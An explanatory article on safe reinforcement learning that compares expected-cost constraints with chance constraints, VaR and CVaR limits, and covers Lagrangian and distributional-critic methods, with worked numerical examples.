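# Tail-risk constraints in reinforcement learning: CVaR, chance constraints and distributional critics compared with expected-cost limits

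## Expected-cost constraints and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Safe reinforcement learning also limits the harm the program does along the way, such as a delivery robot knocking things over as it heads for the door. Most work in the field requires the damage per run, averaged over many runs, to stay within a budget. This still allows a few very bad runs, so a smaller body of work limits the tail of the distribution, meaning the worst runs or the probability of a bad one.

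*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic set-up, in which an agent (the program) acts in an environment. At each step, the agent's policy π picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one run, from a starting state until the task ends or time runs out. The starting state, the policy and the environment can all be random, so the same policy can earn different total rewards in different episodes. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward.

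Cost is a measure of harm, kept separate from reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated robots from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. At each step, navigating robots incur a cost for each safety violation, and running robots incur a cost of 1 if they exceed a speed limit. The episode cost C is the plain sum of these step costs. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the budget for the whole episode is 25.

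Training usually uses a discounted sum, which multiplies a reward or cost that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size. Twenty-five unit costs in the first 25 steps of an episode have a discounted sum of about 22, but the same 25 costs at the very end of a 1,000-step episode have a discounted sum of about 0.001. The implementations that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated train on discounted totals, while the evaluation uses undiscounted ones, so a budget for C must be converted before an algorithm can use it.

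A critic is a learned function (these days a neural network) that predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action. In actor-critic learning, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the policy is the actor, and training alternates between improving the critic's predictions for the current policy and shifting the policy towards actions with better predicted outcomes.

A Markov decision process is the formal version of all this, where "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds one or more costs, each with a budget. With a single cost c and budget d the problem is:

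maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

An expected-cost constraint limits a policy's expected cost to a budget. Below, Jʳ(π) is the expected reward of policy π and Jᶜ(π) is its expected cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) notes that an optimal policy may have to randomise. Mixing a high-cost action with a low-cost one can make the expected cost equal the budget when neither action would do so alone.

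### Why the mean became the standard

Expected-cost constraints are popular because they are convenient, not because the mean is the best description of safety. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. They attribute the popularity of this one to expected cost having the same structure as expected reward, which allows methods built for reward to carry over.

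The most useful part of that structure is the Bellman equation. Let Qᶜ(s, a) be the expected discounted cost from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Then

Qᶜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Qᶜ(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. The equation holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the cost from here onwards splits into this step's cost and the expected cost from the next step on. It also gives a training recipe. Take one recorded step, compute the right-hand side using the critic's current prediction for (s′, a′), and move the prediction for (s, a) towards the result. A reward critic learns in the same way, and one can reuse the code.

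Most other summaries of a distribution do not split like this. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 8% chance of a cost of 1. The mean costs of the steps add up to the episode's mean, 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16. But the 90% quantile, the smallest level that cost stays within at least 90% of the time, is 0 for each step and 1 for the episode, because about 15% of episodes incur some cost. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved more generally that in undiscounted problems of fixed length, dynamic programming (solving a problem backwards step by step with Bellman equations) can exactly optimise only generalised means, a family that includes the ordinary average. This holds even when the algorithm tracks the full distribution of outcomes.

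The other convenient property is linearity. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Expected cost is then

Jᶜ(π) = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

summed over all states and actions, and expected reward has the same form with r in place of c. For a small problem with known dynamics one can forget about policies and search over tables x directly. The objective is linear in x and so is the budget. The only other requirements are that no entry is negative and that the visits balance (the visits to each state equal its share of the starts plus the discounted arrivals from other states), and these are linear too. That makes a CMDP a linear programme, which standard software solves, and the policy follows from the table by dividing each entry by its state's total.

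The constraint leaves out how visits are grouped into episodes, because the table x pools visits over all episodes. Ignoring discounting, 1,000 contacts with a hazard over 100 episodes can produce the same entry in x whether every episode had 10 contacts or 10 episodes had 100 each and the other 90 had none.

### The Lagrangian method and SAC-Lagrangian

A robot with continuous sensor readings has far too many states for a table. The common approach there is to turn the constraint into a price. The Lagrangian of the problem is

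L(π, λ) = Jʳ(π) − λ (Jᶜ(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, since the term λd does not depend on the policy. The remaining problem is to find the right price, and the method does this by trial. Between policy updates it sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η (Jᶜ(π) − d))

with a small step size η. When mean cost is above budget the price of cost rises, and when it is below budget the price falls.

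It isn't obvious that this works, because the problem is not convex in the policy, and in non-convex problems even the best multiplier can leave a gap between the optimum of the penalized problem and that of the constrained one. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) showed in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero here if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare. The proof relies on linearity. Averaging the visit tables of the best policies for two different cost limits gives the visit table of another policy, whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, which is the property needed for a zero gap. The result holds approximately for sufficiently flexible neural-network policies.

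This describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Tetteh and Fleming point out that with neural networks the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the mean constraint is met. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that the method does not bound violations during training.

SAC-Lagrangian is a widely used implementation, and later tail-constrained methods modify it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an actor-critic algorithm that learns from a store of past steps and rewards the policy for some randomness, so that it keeps exploring. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, added a multiplier to SAC to teach a four-legged robot to walk with few falls. Their constraint applied at every time step and limited how far the robot's torso tilted (15 degrees of pitch, 30 of roll). Yang, Simão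 and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, give the version for a budget on the cumulative cost. It has a reward critic Qʳ and a cost critic Qᶜ. The policy update lowers the loss

E[β log π(a|s) − Qʳ(s, a) + λ Qᶜ(s, a)]

where the states come from the store, the actions come from the current policy, and β is the weight on randomness. The multiplier update lowers the loss

E[λ (d − Qᶜ(s, a))]

The derivative of that second loss with respect to λ is d − E[Qᶜ], so a gradient descent step adds η(E[Qᶜ] − d) to λ. This is the earlier rule with the critic's prediction in place of the mean cost. The substitution is slightly inexact because the stored states come from throughout the episode. The update therefore compares d with the expected cost from a typical stored state onwards, which can differ from the expected cost of a whole episode.

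*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces CPO, a method that does not carry a Lagrange multiplier from one update to the next. Each update instead looks for the highest estimated reward among policies close to the current one whose estimated mean cost is within d. The estimates are usable because the policies are close, which also gives a worst-case bound on how far one update can exceed d. The bound applies only to the mean cost, and it is loose in practice because it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

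### Policies that meet the limit and still go wrong

Tetteh and Fleming give the simplest example. A policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, comfortably within the budget of 25, and one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Compare it with two other policies that have the same mean:

| Costs over 100 episodes | Mean cost | Change in λ at d = 25 | Episodes over budget | Worst episode |
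| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 in every episode | 10 | −15η | 0 | 10 |
| 0 in 90 episodes, 100 in ten | 10 | −15η | 10 | 100 |
| 0 in 99 episodes, 1,000 in one | 10 | −15η | 1 | 1,000 |

The multiplier update depends only on the difference between mean cost and budget, which is 10 − 25 = −15 in every row. It therefore reduces λ, the penalty weight on cost, by the same amount for all three policies (unless λ has already reached zero). For the policy in the middle row, this is the wrong direction by any reading of "safe", because a smaller penalty makes the next policy update more likely to accept more high-cost episodes. The constraint allows this until a quarter of all episodes cost 100.

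The policy update also penalizes actions only by their expected cost, through the term λQᶜ(s, a), so two actions with the same expected cost get the same penalty, even if the cost of one varies much more. Yang and colleagues observe that, among policies within the limit, the method will therefore favor one with higher return and higher cost variance over one with lower return and lower variance. For policies trained with CPO on one navigation task, Tetteh and Fleming measured a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but an average of 139 over the worst tenth of episodes.

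A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost while exceeding it in most episodes, rather than in a few disastrous ones. Yang and colleagues show this with a small CMDP in which each episode has two steps. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays put, for no reward or cost. The limit on expected cost is 1.95 per episode. They describe an approximately optimal policy for the Lagrangian method that moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its expected cost is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, which is within the limit. But moving twice costs 2, and the policy does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

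A better optimiser would make violations more frequent. Reward equals cost here, so the best policies are exactly those with a mean cost of 1.95. An episode costs at most 2 if the agent moves twice and at most 1 otherwise, so if q is the probability of moving twice, the mean cost is at most 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. A mean of 1.95 therefore requires q ≥ 0.95, which means every optimal policy for this CMDP breaks the limit in at least 95% of episodes.

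The overshoot is only 0.05, and the example is meant to show that an expected-cost limit is the wrong constraint for a designer who wants no episode to reach 2. A designer who minds frequent small excesses or rare large ones has to limit them explicitly, either by capping the probability of going over budget (a chance constraint) or by capping the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk, CVaR).

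### What a limit on the mean does guarantee

A limit on the mean does say something about bad episodes, as long as costs are never negative. For any level k > 0, an episode with C ≥ k contributes at least k to the total, and the other episodes contribute at least zero. So E[C] ≥ k · P(C ≥ k). Dividing by k and using E[C] ≤ d gives Markov's inequality for a constrained policy:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k

With d = 25 and k = 100, the probability that an episode costs 100 or more is at most 25/100, or 25%. The mean alone gives no tighter bound, because a policy with a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes and zero in the rest has a mean of exactly 25. At k = 250 the bound is 10%. At k = 25, the budget itself, it is 100%, which is uninformative. In the two-step CMDP, the probability of reaching a cost of 2 is at most 1.95/2 = 97.5%. An agent attains this bound if it tosses one weighted coin at the start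 to decide whether to move twice or not at all.

The inequality requires the true mean of the quantity it bounds. If training enforces a limit on discounted cost, the guarantee covers only discounted cost. As the earlier arithmetic about late costs shows, that can imply little about C. The inequality also fails if some steps have negative cost, because a credit in one episode can offset a very large cost in another.

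A designer can sometimes lower d until the bound is small enough. If cost counts the steps spent in unsafe states, setting k = 1 turns a budget of 0.01 into a 1% cap on the probability of entering one at all. Wachi and colleagues describe this approximation, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar implication from a specially chosen cost. When the budget is 25, lowering it enough can exclude policies that already meet the tail limit. Holding P(C ≥ 100) to 1% through the mean alone requires d = 1, which rules out a policy that costs 10 in every episode and so never comes near 100.

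The spread of costs distinguishes policies that have the same mean cost. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability that C is at least k by σ²/(σ² + (k − μ)²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of cost and k is above μ. For the policy that costs 10 every time, σ is 0 and the bound on reaching 100 is zero. For the policy with ten episodes at 100, σ is 30 and the bound is 900/(900 + 8,100) = 10%, which is exactly how often those episodes occur.

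## Three ways to limit the cost tail: chance constraints, value at risk and CVaR

A tail limit needs a budget d and a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes that count as the tail. With d = 25 and α = 0.05, the chance constraint

P(C > d) ≤ α

allows at most one episode in twenty to cost more than 25. This is the natural form when going over budget is itself the harm. Tangri and Calliess mention an investor who wants to avoid a margin call (a broker's demand for more collateral) and a robot that must not destroy its own components.

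A chance constraint is an expected-cost constraint in which the cost is 1 if the unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) express the probability of reaching a bad state, one that the agent cannot leave, as the expected value of such a cost. A budget can be handled the same way, with a cost of 1 for an episode in which C ends up above d and 0 otherwise. But this cost depends on the whole episode, so the current state and action no longer determine it.

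### Value at risk

Line up a policy's episodes from cheapest to most expensive. The u-quantile of cost is, roughly, the cost of the episode a fraction u of the way along the line. The exact definition is

F⁻¹(u) = min{k : P(C ≤ k) ≥ u}

and the minimum is there because costs can tie or skip values, in which case no level k may satisfy P(C ≤ k) = u exactly. Value at risk (VaR) is the quantile at u = 1 − α. Equivalently,

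VaR = min{k : P(C > k) ≤ α}

The term VaR comes from finance, where papers often label it by the confidence level 1 − α, so their "95% VaR" is VaR at α = 0.05.

A limit on VaR and a chance constraint are the same constraint. P(C > k) never increases as k rises, so the values of k that satisfy P(C > k) ≤ α are VaR and everything above it. The chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ α therefore holds exactly when VaR ≤ d, where d is the budget. The only difference is that the chance constraint compares a probability with α, while the VaR limit compares a cost with d.

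### Averaging the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst α fraction of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Many descriptions define it instead as the expected cost given that cost exceeds VaR. For a continuous distribution that is the same thing. It goes wrong when a lump of probability sits exactly at VaR, and such lumps are normal in safe reinforcement learning, where the step cost is often 0 or 1 and many episodes can have the same total. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out the general case. For a cost that takes separate values, their formula amounts to

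CVaR = (1/α) [(α − P(C > VaR)) · VaR + Σ c · P(C = c)]

where the sum runs over the costs c above VaR. In other words, take every outcome worse than VaR, and if these make up less than α of the probability, fill the rest of the tail with outcomes that cost exactly VaR.

Consider a policy whose episodes cost 0 with probability 0.90, 20 with probability 0.08 and 500 with probability 0.02. At α = 0.05 its VaR is 20, because the probability of costing more than 0 is 0.10, which is too high, and the probability of costing more than 20 is 0.02. The worst 5% of episodes therefore consists of the 2% that cost 500 and another 3% that cost 20:

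CVaR = (0.03 × 20 + 0.02 × 500)/0.05 = 10.6/0.05 = 212

The shortcuts give very different answers. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 500, which is the CVaR for α = 0.02. Averaging all costs at or above VaR gives 11.6/0.10 = 116, which is the CVaR for α = 0.10. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, also warn that definitions which agree for continuous losses can give different values for discontinuous ones.

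The same care applies to a finite sample, which is always discrete. Tetteh and Fleming run 100 test episodes and use α = 0.1, so they can average the ten highest costs. With 50 episodes and α = 0.05, the tail is 2.5 episodes, so the estimate adds the two highest costs to half of the third highest and divides by 2.5.

### The limits applied to one policy

In the next table, the policy is the same and only the cost of its worst 2% of episodes changes. The budget is 25 and α is 0.05.

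| Cost of the worst 2% | Mean | P(C > 25) | VaR | CVaR | Limits broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 20 | 24 | none |
| 500 | 11.6 | 0.02 | 20 | 212 | CVaR |
| 1,100 | 23.6 | 0.02 | 20 | 452 | CVaR |
| 1,200 | 25.6 | 0.02 | 20 | 492 | CVaR and mean |

The chance constraint holds in every row, and it would still hold if the worst episodes cost a million, because it depends only on how often cost exceeds the budget, not by how much. Each extra 100 on the worst episodes raises the mean by only 2 but raises CVaR by 40.

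For the same budget d, CVaR ≤ d is the strictest of the three limits. CVaR averages quantiles that are all at least VaR, so CVaR ≥ VaR. The average of the worst outcomes also cannot be below the average of all outcomes, so CVaR ≥ E[C]. Keeping CVaR within d therefore enforces both the chance constraint and the expected-cost constraint. However, the policies with worst costs of 500 and 1,100 meet both of these weaker limits and still exceed the CVaR limit by a wide margin.

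Neither the limit on the mean nor the chance constraint is always stricter. The policy in the last row meets the chance constraint but breaks the limit on the mean. The earlier policy, with a mean of 10 and a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes, meets the limit on the mean but breaks the chance constraint, because twice the permitted share of its episodes go over budget.

The constraint CVaR ≤ d still lets some episodes go over budget, as in the row with a worst cost of 30, but it limits their frequency and severity together. To bring the original policy's CVaR down from 212 to 25, a designer could accept the same 2% of bad episodes if they cost at most 32.5 each. Alternatively, the bad episodes could still cost 500 each if they fell from one in 50 to about one in 1,920, with the others now costing nothing.

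Whether that trade is right depends on what the budget represents. If exceeding it destroys the robot, costs of 26 and 1,100 are equally bad. A CVaR limit will then rule out policies that meet the designer's actual requirement, and the agent may give up reward for no benefit. If cost counts collisions or time spent in a dangerous area, severity matters, and a chance constraint doesn't measure it. A designer can also combine limits. Rockafellar and Uryasev allow several CVaR constraints at once, each with its own tail fraction and budget. Since CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, "mean at most 10 and CVaR at most 60" fits the same scheme.

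Another practical weakness of VaR is that a small change in α can change it greatly. For the original policy, tightening α from 0.021 to 0.019 raises VaR from 20 to 500, while CVaR rises only from 477 to 500. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR changes continuously with α.

The difference between VaR and CVaR would matter little if costs were normally distributed. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) shows that for normal losses, each measure equals the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. At α = 0.05 the multiples are about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for CVaR, so a limit on one is a limit on the other with a different budget. But the example policy's costs are not normal. Their standard deviation is about 70, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a VaR of 127 and a CVaR of 156. The normal approximation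 therefore greatly overstates the policy's VaR, which is 20, and understates its CVaR, which is 212.

### Lowering the mean budget instead

The mean also limits how large CVaR can be, provided costs are never negative. The worst α fraction of outcomes contributes α · CVaR to the mean, and the remaining outcomes contribute at least zero. So α · CVaR ≤ E[C], which gives

CVaR ≤ E[C]/α

For the example policy, the bound is 11.6/0.05 = 232, not far above the true CVaR of 212, because nearly all of the policy's cost falls in its worst 5% of episodes.

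An expected-cost limit of αd therefore guarantees CVaR ≤ d. This shortcut is appealing because it works with any existing algorithm for mean constraints and only requires lowering the budget from 25 to 1.25.

The bound allows for the worst case, in which the 95% of episodes with the lowest cost have no cost. When every episode has the same cost, CVaR equals the mean and the substitute is 20 times stricter than necessary. Suppose the only route to the goal crosses a hazard, so that reaching it always costs exactly 5. A policy that takes this route every time has a CVaR of 5, which is a fifth of the budget, but the substitute rules it out. The agent could still satisfy the substitute by attempting the task in a quarter of its episodes and standing still in the others, for a mean cost of 1.25, but it would then fail the task in three quarters of its episodes.

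This extra strictness does not even buy a better general bound on the probability of a disaster. If a fraction p of episodes, smaller than α, costs at least k, those episodes alone contribute pk/α to CVaR. So CVaR ≤ d already implies, for any k above d,

P(C ≥ k) ≤ αd/k

which is exactly what Markov's inequality gives for a mean limit of αd. With d = 25 and α = 0.05, the probability of an episode costing 100 or more is at most 1.25% under either limit, compared with 25% under a mean limit of 25.

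A smaller cut to the mean budget can be enough. On two tasks with simulated running robots, Tetteh and Fleming trained Lagrangian methods with lower internal budgets, which brought CVaR at α = 0.1 within the budget of 25 while keeping a useful level of reward. Choosing the size of the cut still requires measuring the tail, because the ratio of CVaR to the mean depends on the shape of the cost distribution, which changes as the policy learns.

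### Coherence

A different argument for CVaR concerns how risks add up. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure coherent if it has them all. For a risk measure ρ and random costs X and Y, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X never exceeds Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation: adding a fixed cost a to every outcome adds a to the risk, so ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a.
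- Homogeneity: multiplying every cost by b ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by b.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

VaR is not subadditive. In the earlier example of two steps, each with an independent 8% chance of a cost of 1, VaR at α = 0.1 is 0 for each step but 1 for the whole episode. This happens because an event with a probability below α does not raise VaR on its own, but the probability that at least one of several such events occurs can exceed α.

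CVaR is already positive for a single step, at 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. The episode costs 2 with probability 0.0064, and the remaining 0.0936 of its worst tenth costs 1, so its CVaR is (0.0064 × 2 + 0.0936 × 1)/0.1 = 1.064. That is below the sum of the two steps' CVaRs, 1.6, as subadditivity requires. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that CVaR is coherent for any loss distribution with a finite mean, provided it is defined by splitting the lump of probability at VaR; the two shortcut averages are not coherent.

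Because CVaR is subadditive, a safety designer can divide a total budget among separate costs. If collisions get a CVaR budget of 15 and speeding gets 10, and the policy meets both, then the CVaR of the total is at most 25, whether or not collisions and speeding tend to happen together. Separate VaR limits of 15 and 10 at the same α do not guarantee that the VaR of the total is at most 25. But coherence alone does not make a measure suitable for limiting tails, because the mean is coherent too.

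CVaR still weights all outcomes in the tail equally and ignores the rest. Spectral risk measures relax this by averaging CVaRs at different tail fractions, with weights chosen by the designer. For instance, giving equal weight to the mean (α = 1) and CVaR at α = 0.05 assigns the example policy a risk of 0.5 × 11.6 + 0.5 × 212 = 111.8. *Spectral measures of risk* develops an equivalent description that puts a weight φ(u) on each quantile F⁻¹(u). For costs, the result is coherent if the weights are non-negative, average to 1 and never decrease as outcomes get worse. CVaR meets these conditions with a weight of 0 outside the tail and 1/α inside it. VaR violates the last condition because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse ones.

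### CVaR as a minimum

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because it refers to VaR, which itself changes whenever the policy does. The main result of the 1999 paper by Rockafellar and Uryasev removes the need to know VaR in advance. They proved it for continuous losses, and their 2002 paper extends it to all the others:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[(C − ν)⁺] }

Here the number ν is a trial threshold, and (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost C exceeds ν, or zero if it doesn't.

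To see why this works, raise ν slightly. The first term grows at rate 1. The second shrinks at rate P(C > ν)/α, since every episode above the threshold now exceeds it by a little less. The total therefore falls while P(C > ν) is greater than α and rises once it is smaller, so the threshold VaR attains the minimum. For the example policy at α = 0.05:

| Threshold ν | E[(C − ν)⁺] | ν + 20 · E[(C − ν)⁺] |
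| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.6 | 232 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 222 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 212 |
| 25 | 9.5 | 215 |
| 500 | 0 | 500 |

The minimum is 212 at ν = 20, which are the CVaR and VaR found earlier. The value at ν = 0 is the mean divided by α, so the bound CVaR ≤ E[C]/α is what the formula gives with the threshold left at zero. Any other threshold also gives an upper bound on CVaR. A policy therefore satisfies CVaR ≤ d exactly when at least one ν satisfies

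E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(d − ν)

In portfolio problems the formula has another advantage. If the loss is a convex function of the investor's decision, CVaR is too, so any local minimum is also a global one. Rockafellar and Uryasev call it essential to the convexity results that the decision does not affect the probabilities of the random events. Portfolio models meet this assumption because the investor's choice of shares does not change the distribution of market prices in them, but an agent's policy changes which states it meets and how often.

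Choosing at random between two policies that each satisfy a CVaR limit can violate that limit. Let policy A have a cost of 25 in every episode, and let policy B have a cost of 125 in 1% of episodes and zero otherwise. At α = 0.05, both have a CVaR of 25. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode to pick a policy, its cost is 125 with probability 0.005 and 25 with probability 0.5, so its CVaR is (0.005 × 125 + 0.045 × 25)/0.05 = 35. The CVaR rises because A's episodes, each with a cost of 25, fill the rest of the worst 5%, which under B alone had zero cost.

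Expected cost does not have this problem, so the zero-gap argument of Paternain and colleagues works for the mean but does not carry over directly to CVaR. The argument does apply when ν is fixed, because the constraint then limits the expected value of (C − ν)⁺. Policy A satisfies that limit only at ν = 25 and policy B only at ν = 0, so their mixture can violate the CVaR constraint. An algorithm built on the formula therefore has to search for both ν and the policy.

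## Learning the distribution of future cost

To enforce a CVaR limit, an algorithm must estimate the tail of the cost distribution while the policy is still changing. Test episodes can measure the tail for a finished policy, but updating the policy also requires estimating how each action affects it. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, judged sampling impractical for this because training needs a CVaR for every state and action at every update. They instead used a distributional critic, which predicts the probability distribution of future reward. The same approach works for cost.

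### The distributional Bellman equation

Let Z(s, a) be the cost-to-go, the discounted cost from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It is random, and its mean is the prediction Qᶜ(s, a) of an ordinary cost critic. In any one episode, the cost-to-go equals this step's cost plus γ times the cost-to-go from the next step, so the two sides have the same distribution:

Z(s, a) =ᴰ c(s, a) + γ Z(s′, a′)

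The symbol =ᴰ means "has the same distribution as". Taking the mean of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation for Qᶜ.

This recursion works because the equation keeps the probabilities of all outcomes, whereas a similar recursion for a single quantile fails. A backup, which computes the right-hand side once, mixes the distributions for the possible next states and actions according to their probabilities, multiplies every cost by γ and adds the current step's cost.

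Suppose an action costs 1 immediately, and the agent then incurs 50 more with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the backup gives a cost of 1 with probability 0.96 and 51 with probability 0.04. The mean is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 51 = 3. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 4% that cost 51 and another 6% that cost 1:

CVaR = (0.04 × 51 + 0.06 × 1)/0.1 = 21

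An ordinary critic outputs only the 3, so with a budget of 10 the action looks acceptable.

### Convergence of repeated backups

Training starts from an arbitrary guess at Z. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, showed that repeated backups remove the error in that guess if the policy stays fixed. They measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. In its simplest form it is the average gap:

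W₁(U, V) = ∫ |F_U⁻¹(u) − F_V⁻¹(u)| du, with u running from 0 to 1

Applying a backup to two different guesses at Z shrinks the largest distance between them, over all states and actions, to at most γ times its previous size. Adding the same step cost to both guesses leaves the distance unchanged, and discounting multiplies it by γ. Mixing over next states and actions uses the same probabilities for both guesses, so it cannot produce a distance larger than the largest one among the distributions in the mix. This makes the backup a γ-contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, the true distribution of cost-to-go, and repeated backups approach that point from any initial guess. With γ = 0.99, about 460 exact backups reduce the distance a hundredfold. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) restates the result for cost.

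The tail also converges, because the definition of CVaR implies that the CVaRs of two distributions differ by at most W₁/α. But at α = 0.05, a Wasserstein error of 1 can make CVaR wrong by as much as 20.

The result depends on the choice of distance. Suppose one guess puts the later cost at exactly 50 and another at exactly 60. After a backup with a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, the guesses become 50.5 and 60.4, so the Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 9.9. Total variation, which measures how much probability the two distributions place on different outcomes, stays at its maximum of 1 because the distributions still share no outcome. Bellemare and colleagues note that backups are not contractions in total variation or in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common training loss for probability distributions.

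Convergence is also weaker if each backup switches to the action with the best current mean. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with a safe action, which has a reward of 0, and a risky one, which has a reward of 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The risky action is better by ε on average. If the critic underestimates its reward by 2ε, the backup selects the safe action, and the predicted distribution for the preceding state collapses to a single point at 0. The error grows from 2ε to 1, however small ε is. The mean still converges, but the distribution need not. A cost critic predicts the cost of the current policy, so the convergence result for fixed policies applies to it between policy changes, but does not guarantee that the critic keeps up with a policy that changes throughout training.

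The distribution Z describes randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices, but not the critic's uncertainty from limited data. A neural network can predict a narrow range of low costs for a state the agent has never visited. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) estimates the critic's uncertainty separately, by training several distributional critics and measuring how far they disagree at each quantile.

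### Gaussian critics: a mean and a variance

Exact backups are also hard to use in practice, because the number of possible outcomes can grow with every step and a network has to summarise them with a limited set of numbers. The simplest addition to an ordinary critic is an estimate of the variance. WCSAC, the CVaR-constrained version of SAC-Lagrangian that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes this approach from Tang and colleagues. One network outputs the mean Q(s, a) of the cost-to-go, another outputs its variance V(s, a), and the algorithm treats the distribution as Gaussian.

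The variance has a Bellman equation of its own. Write Q′ and V′ for the mean and variance at the next state and action. Squaring c + γZ(s′, a′), taking the expectation and subtracting the squared mean gives

V(s, a) = c² + 2γc E[Q′] + γ² E[V′] + γ² E[Q′²] − Q(s, a)²

where the expectations run over the next state and action, and the state and action determine the step cost c. Substituting Q(s, a) = c + γE[Q′] simplifies this to

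V(s, a) = γ² (E[V′] + Var(Q′))

So the variance combines the randomness that remains after the next step with the differences in mean cost between the states the agent might reach. In the worked example, the agent reaches either a state with a remaining cost of exactly 50 or one with a remaining cost of 0. V′ is therefore zero and Var(Q′) is 50² × 0.04 × 0.96 = 96, which gives a standard deviation of 9.8.

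For training, the algorithm computes a target mean and a target variance from recorded steps and the critic's own predictions at the next state. The loss is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and target normal distributions, which reduces to

(Q − Q_target)² + (√V − √V_target)²

WCSAC uses the first term to train the mean network and the second to train the variance network. It then calculates CVaR with a formula:

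CVaR = Q(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] · √V(s, a)

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ⁻¹(α) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability α. The factor in brackets is about 1.755 at α = 0.1, so the estimated CVaR in the example is 3 + 1.755 × 9.8 = 20.2, close to the true value of 21.

The formula from Yang and colleagues is the one to implement, because Tang and colleagues print the factor as φ(α)/Φ(α), which is 0.735 at α = 0.1 and would lower the estimate to 10.2.

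### Fixed quantiles

A critic can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by predicting its quantiles. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, introduced QR-DQN, which does this for rewards in Atari games. The network outputs N numbers θ₁ to θ_N for each state and action. Each stands for an equal share 1/N of the probability, and θᵢ estimates the quantile at the middle of its share, at level

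uᵢ = (i − 0.5)/N

With ten outputs, the quantile levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An earlier algorithm, C51, instead fixes the possible outcomes and learns their probabilities. The designer must therefore set the range of outcomes in advance, which is awkward when the length of the cost tail is unknown. Quantile outputs can rise as far as needed to fit the data.

The training loss for a quantile at level u weights underestimates and overestimates differently. If δ is the target minus the prediction, the loss is uδ when the prediction is too low and (1 − u)|δ| when it is too high. At level 0.9, a prediction 10 too low incurs a loss of 9, while one 10 too high incurs a loss of 1. Each target above the prediction therefore raises the prediction by 0.9 times a small step size, and each target below lowers it by 0.1 times that step size. These updates balance when 10% of targets lie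 above the prediction, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

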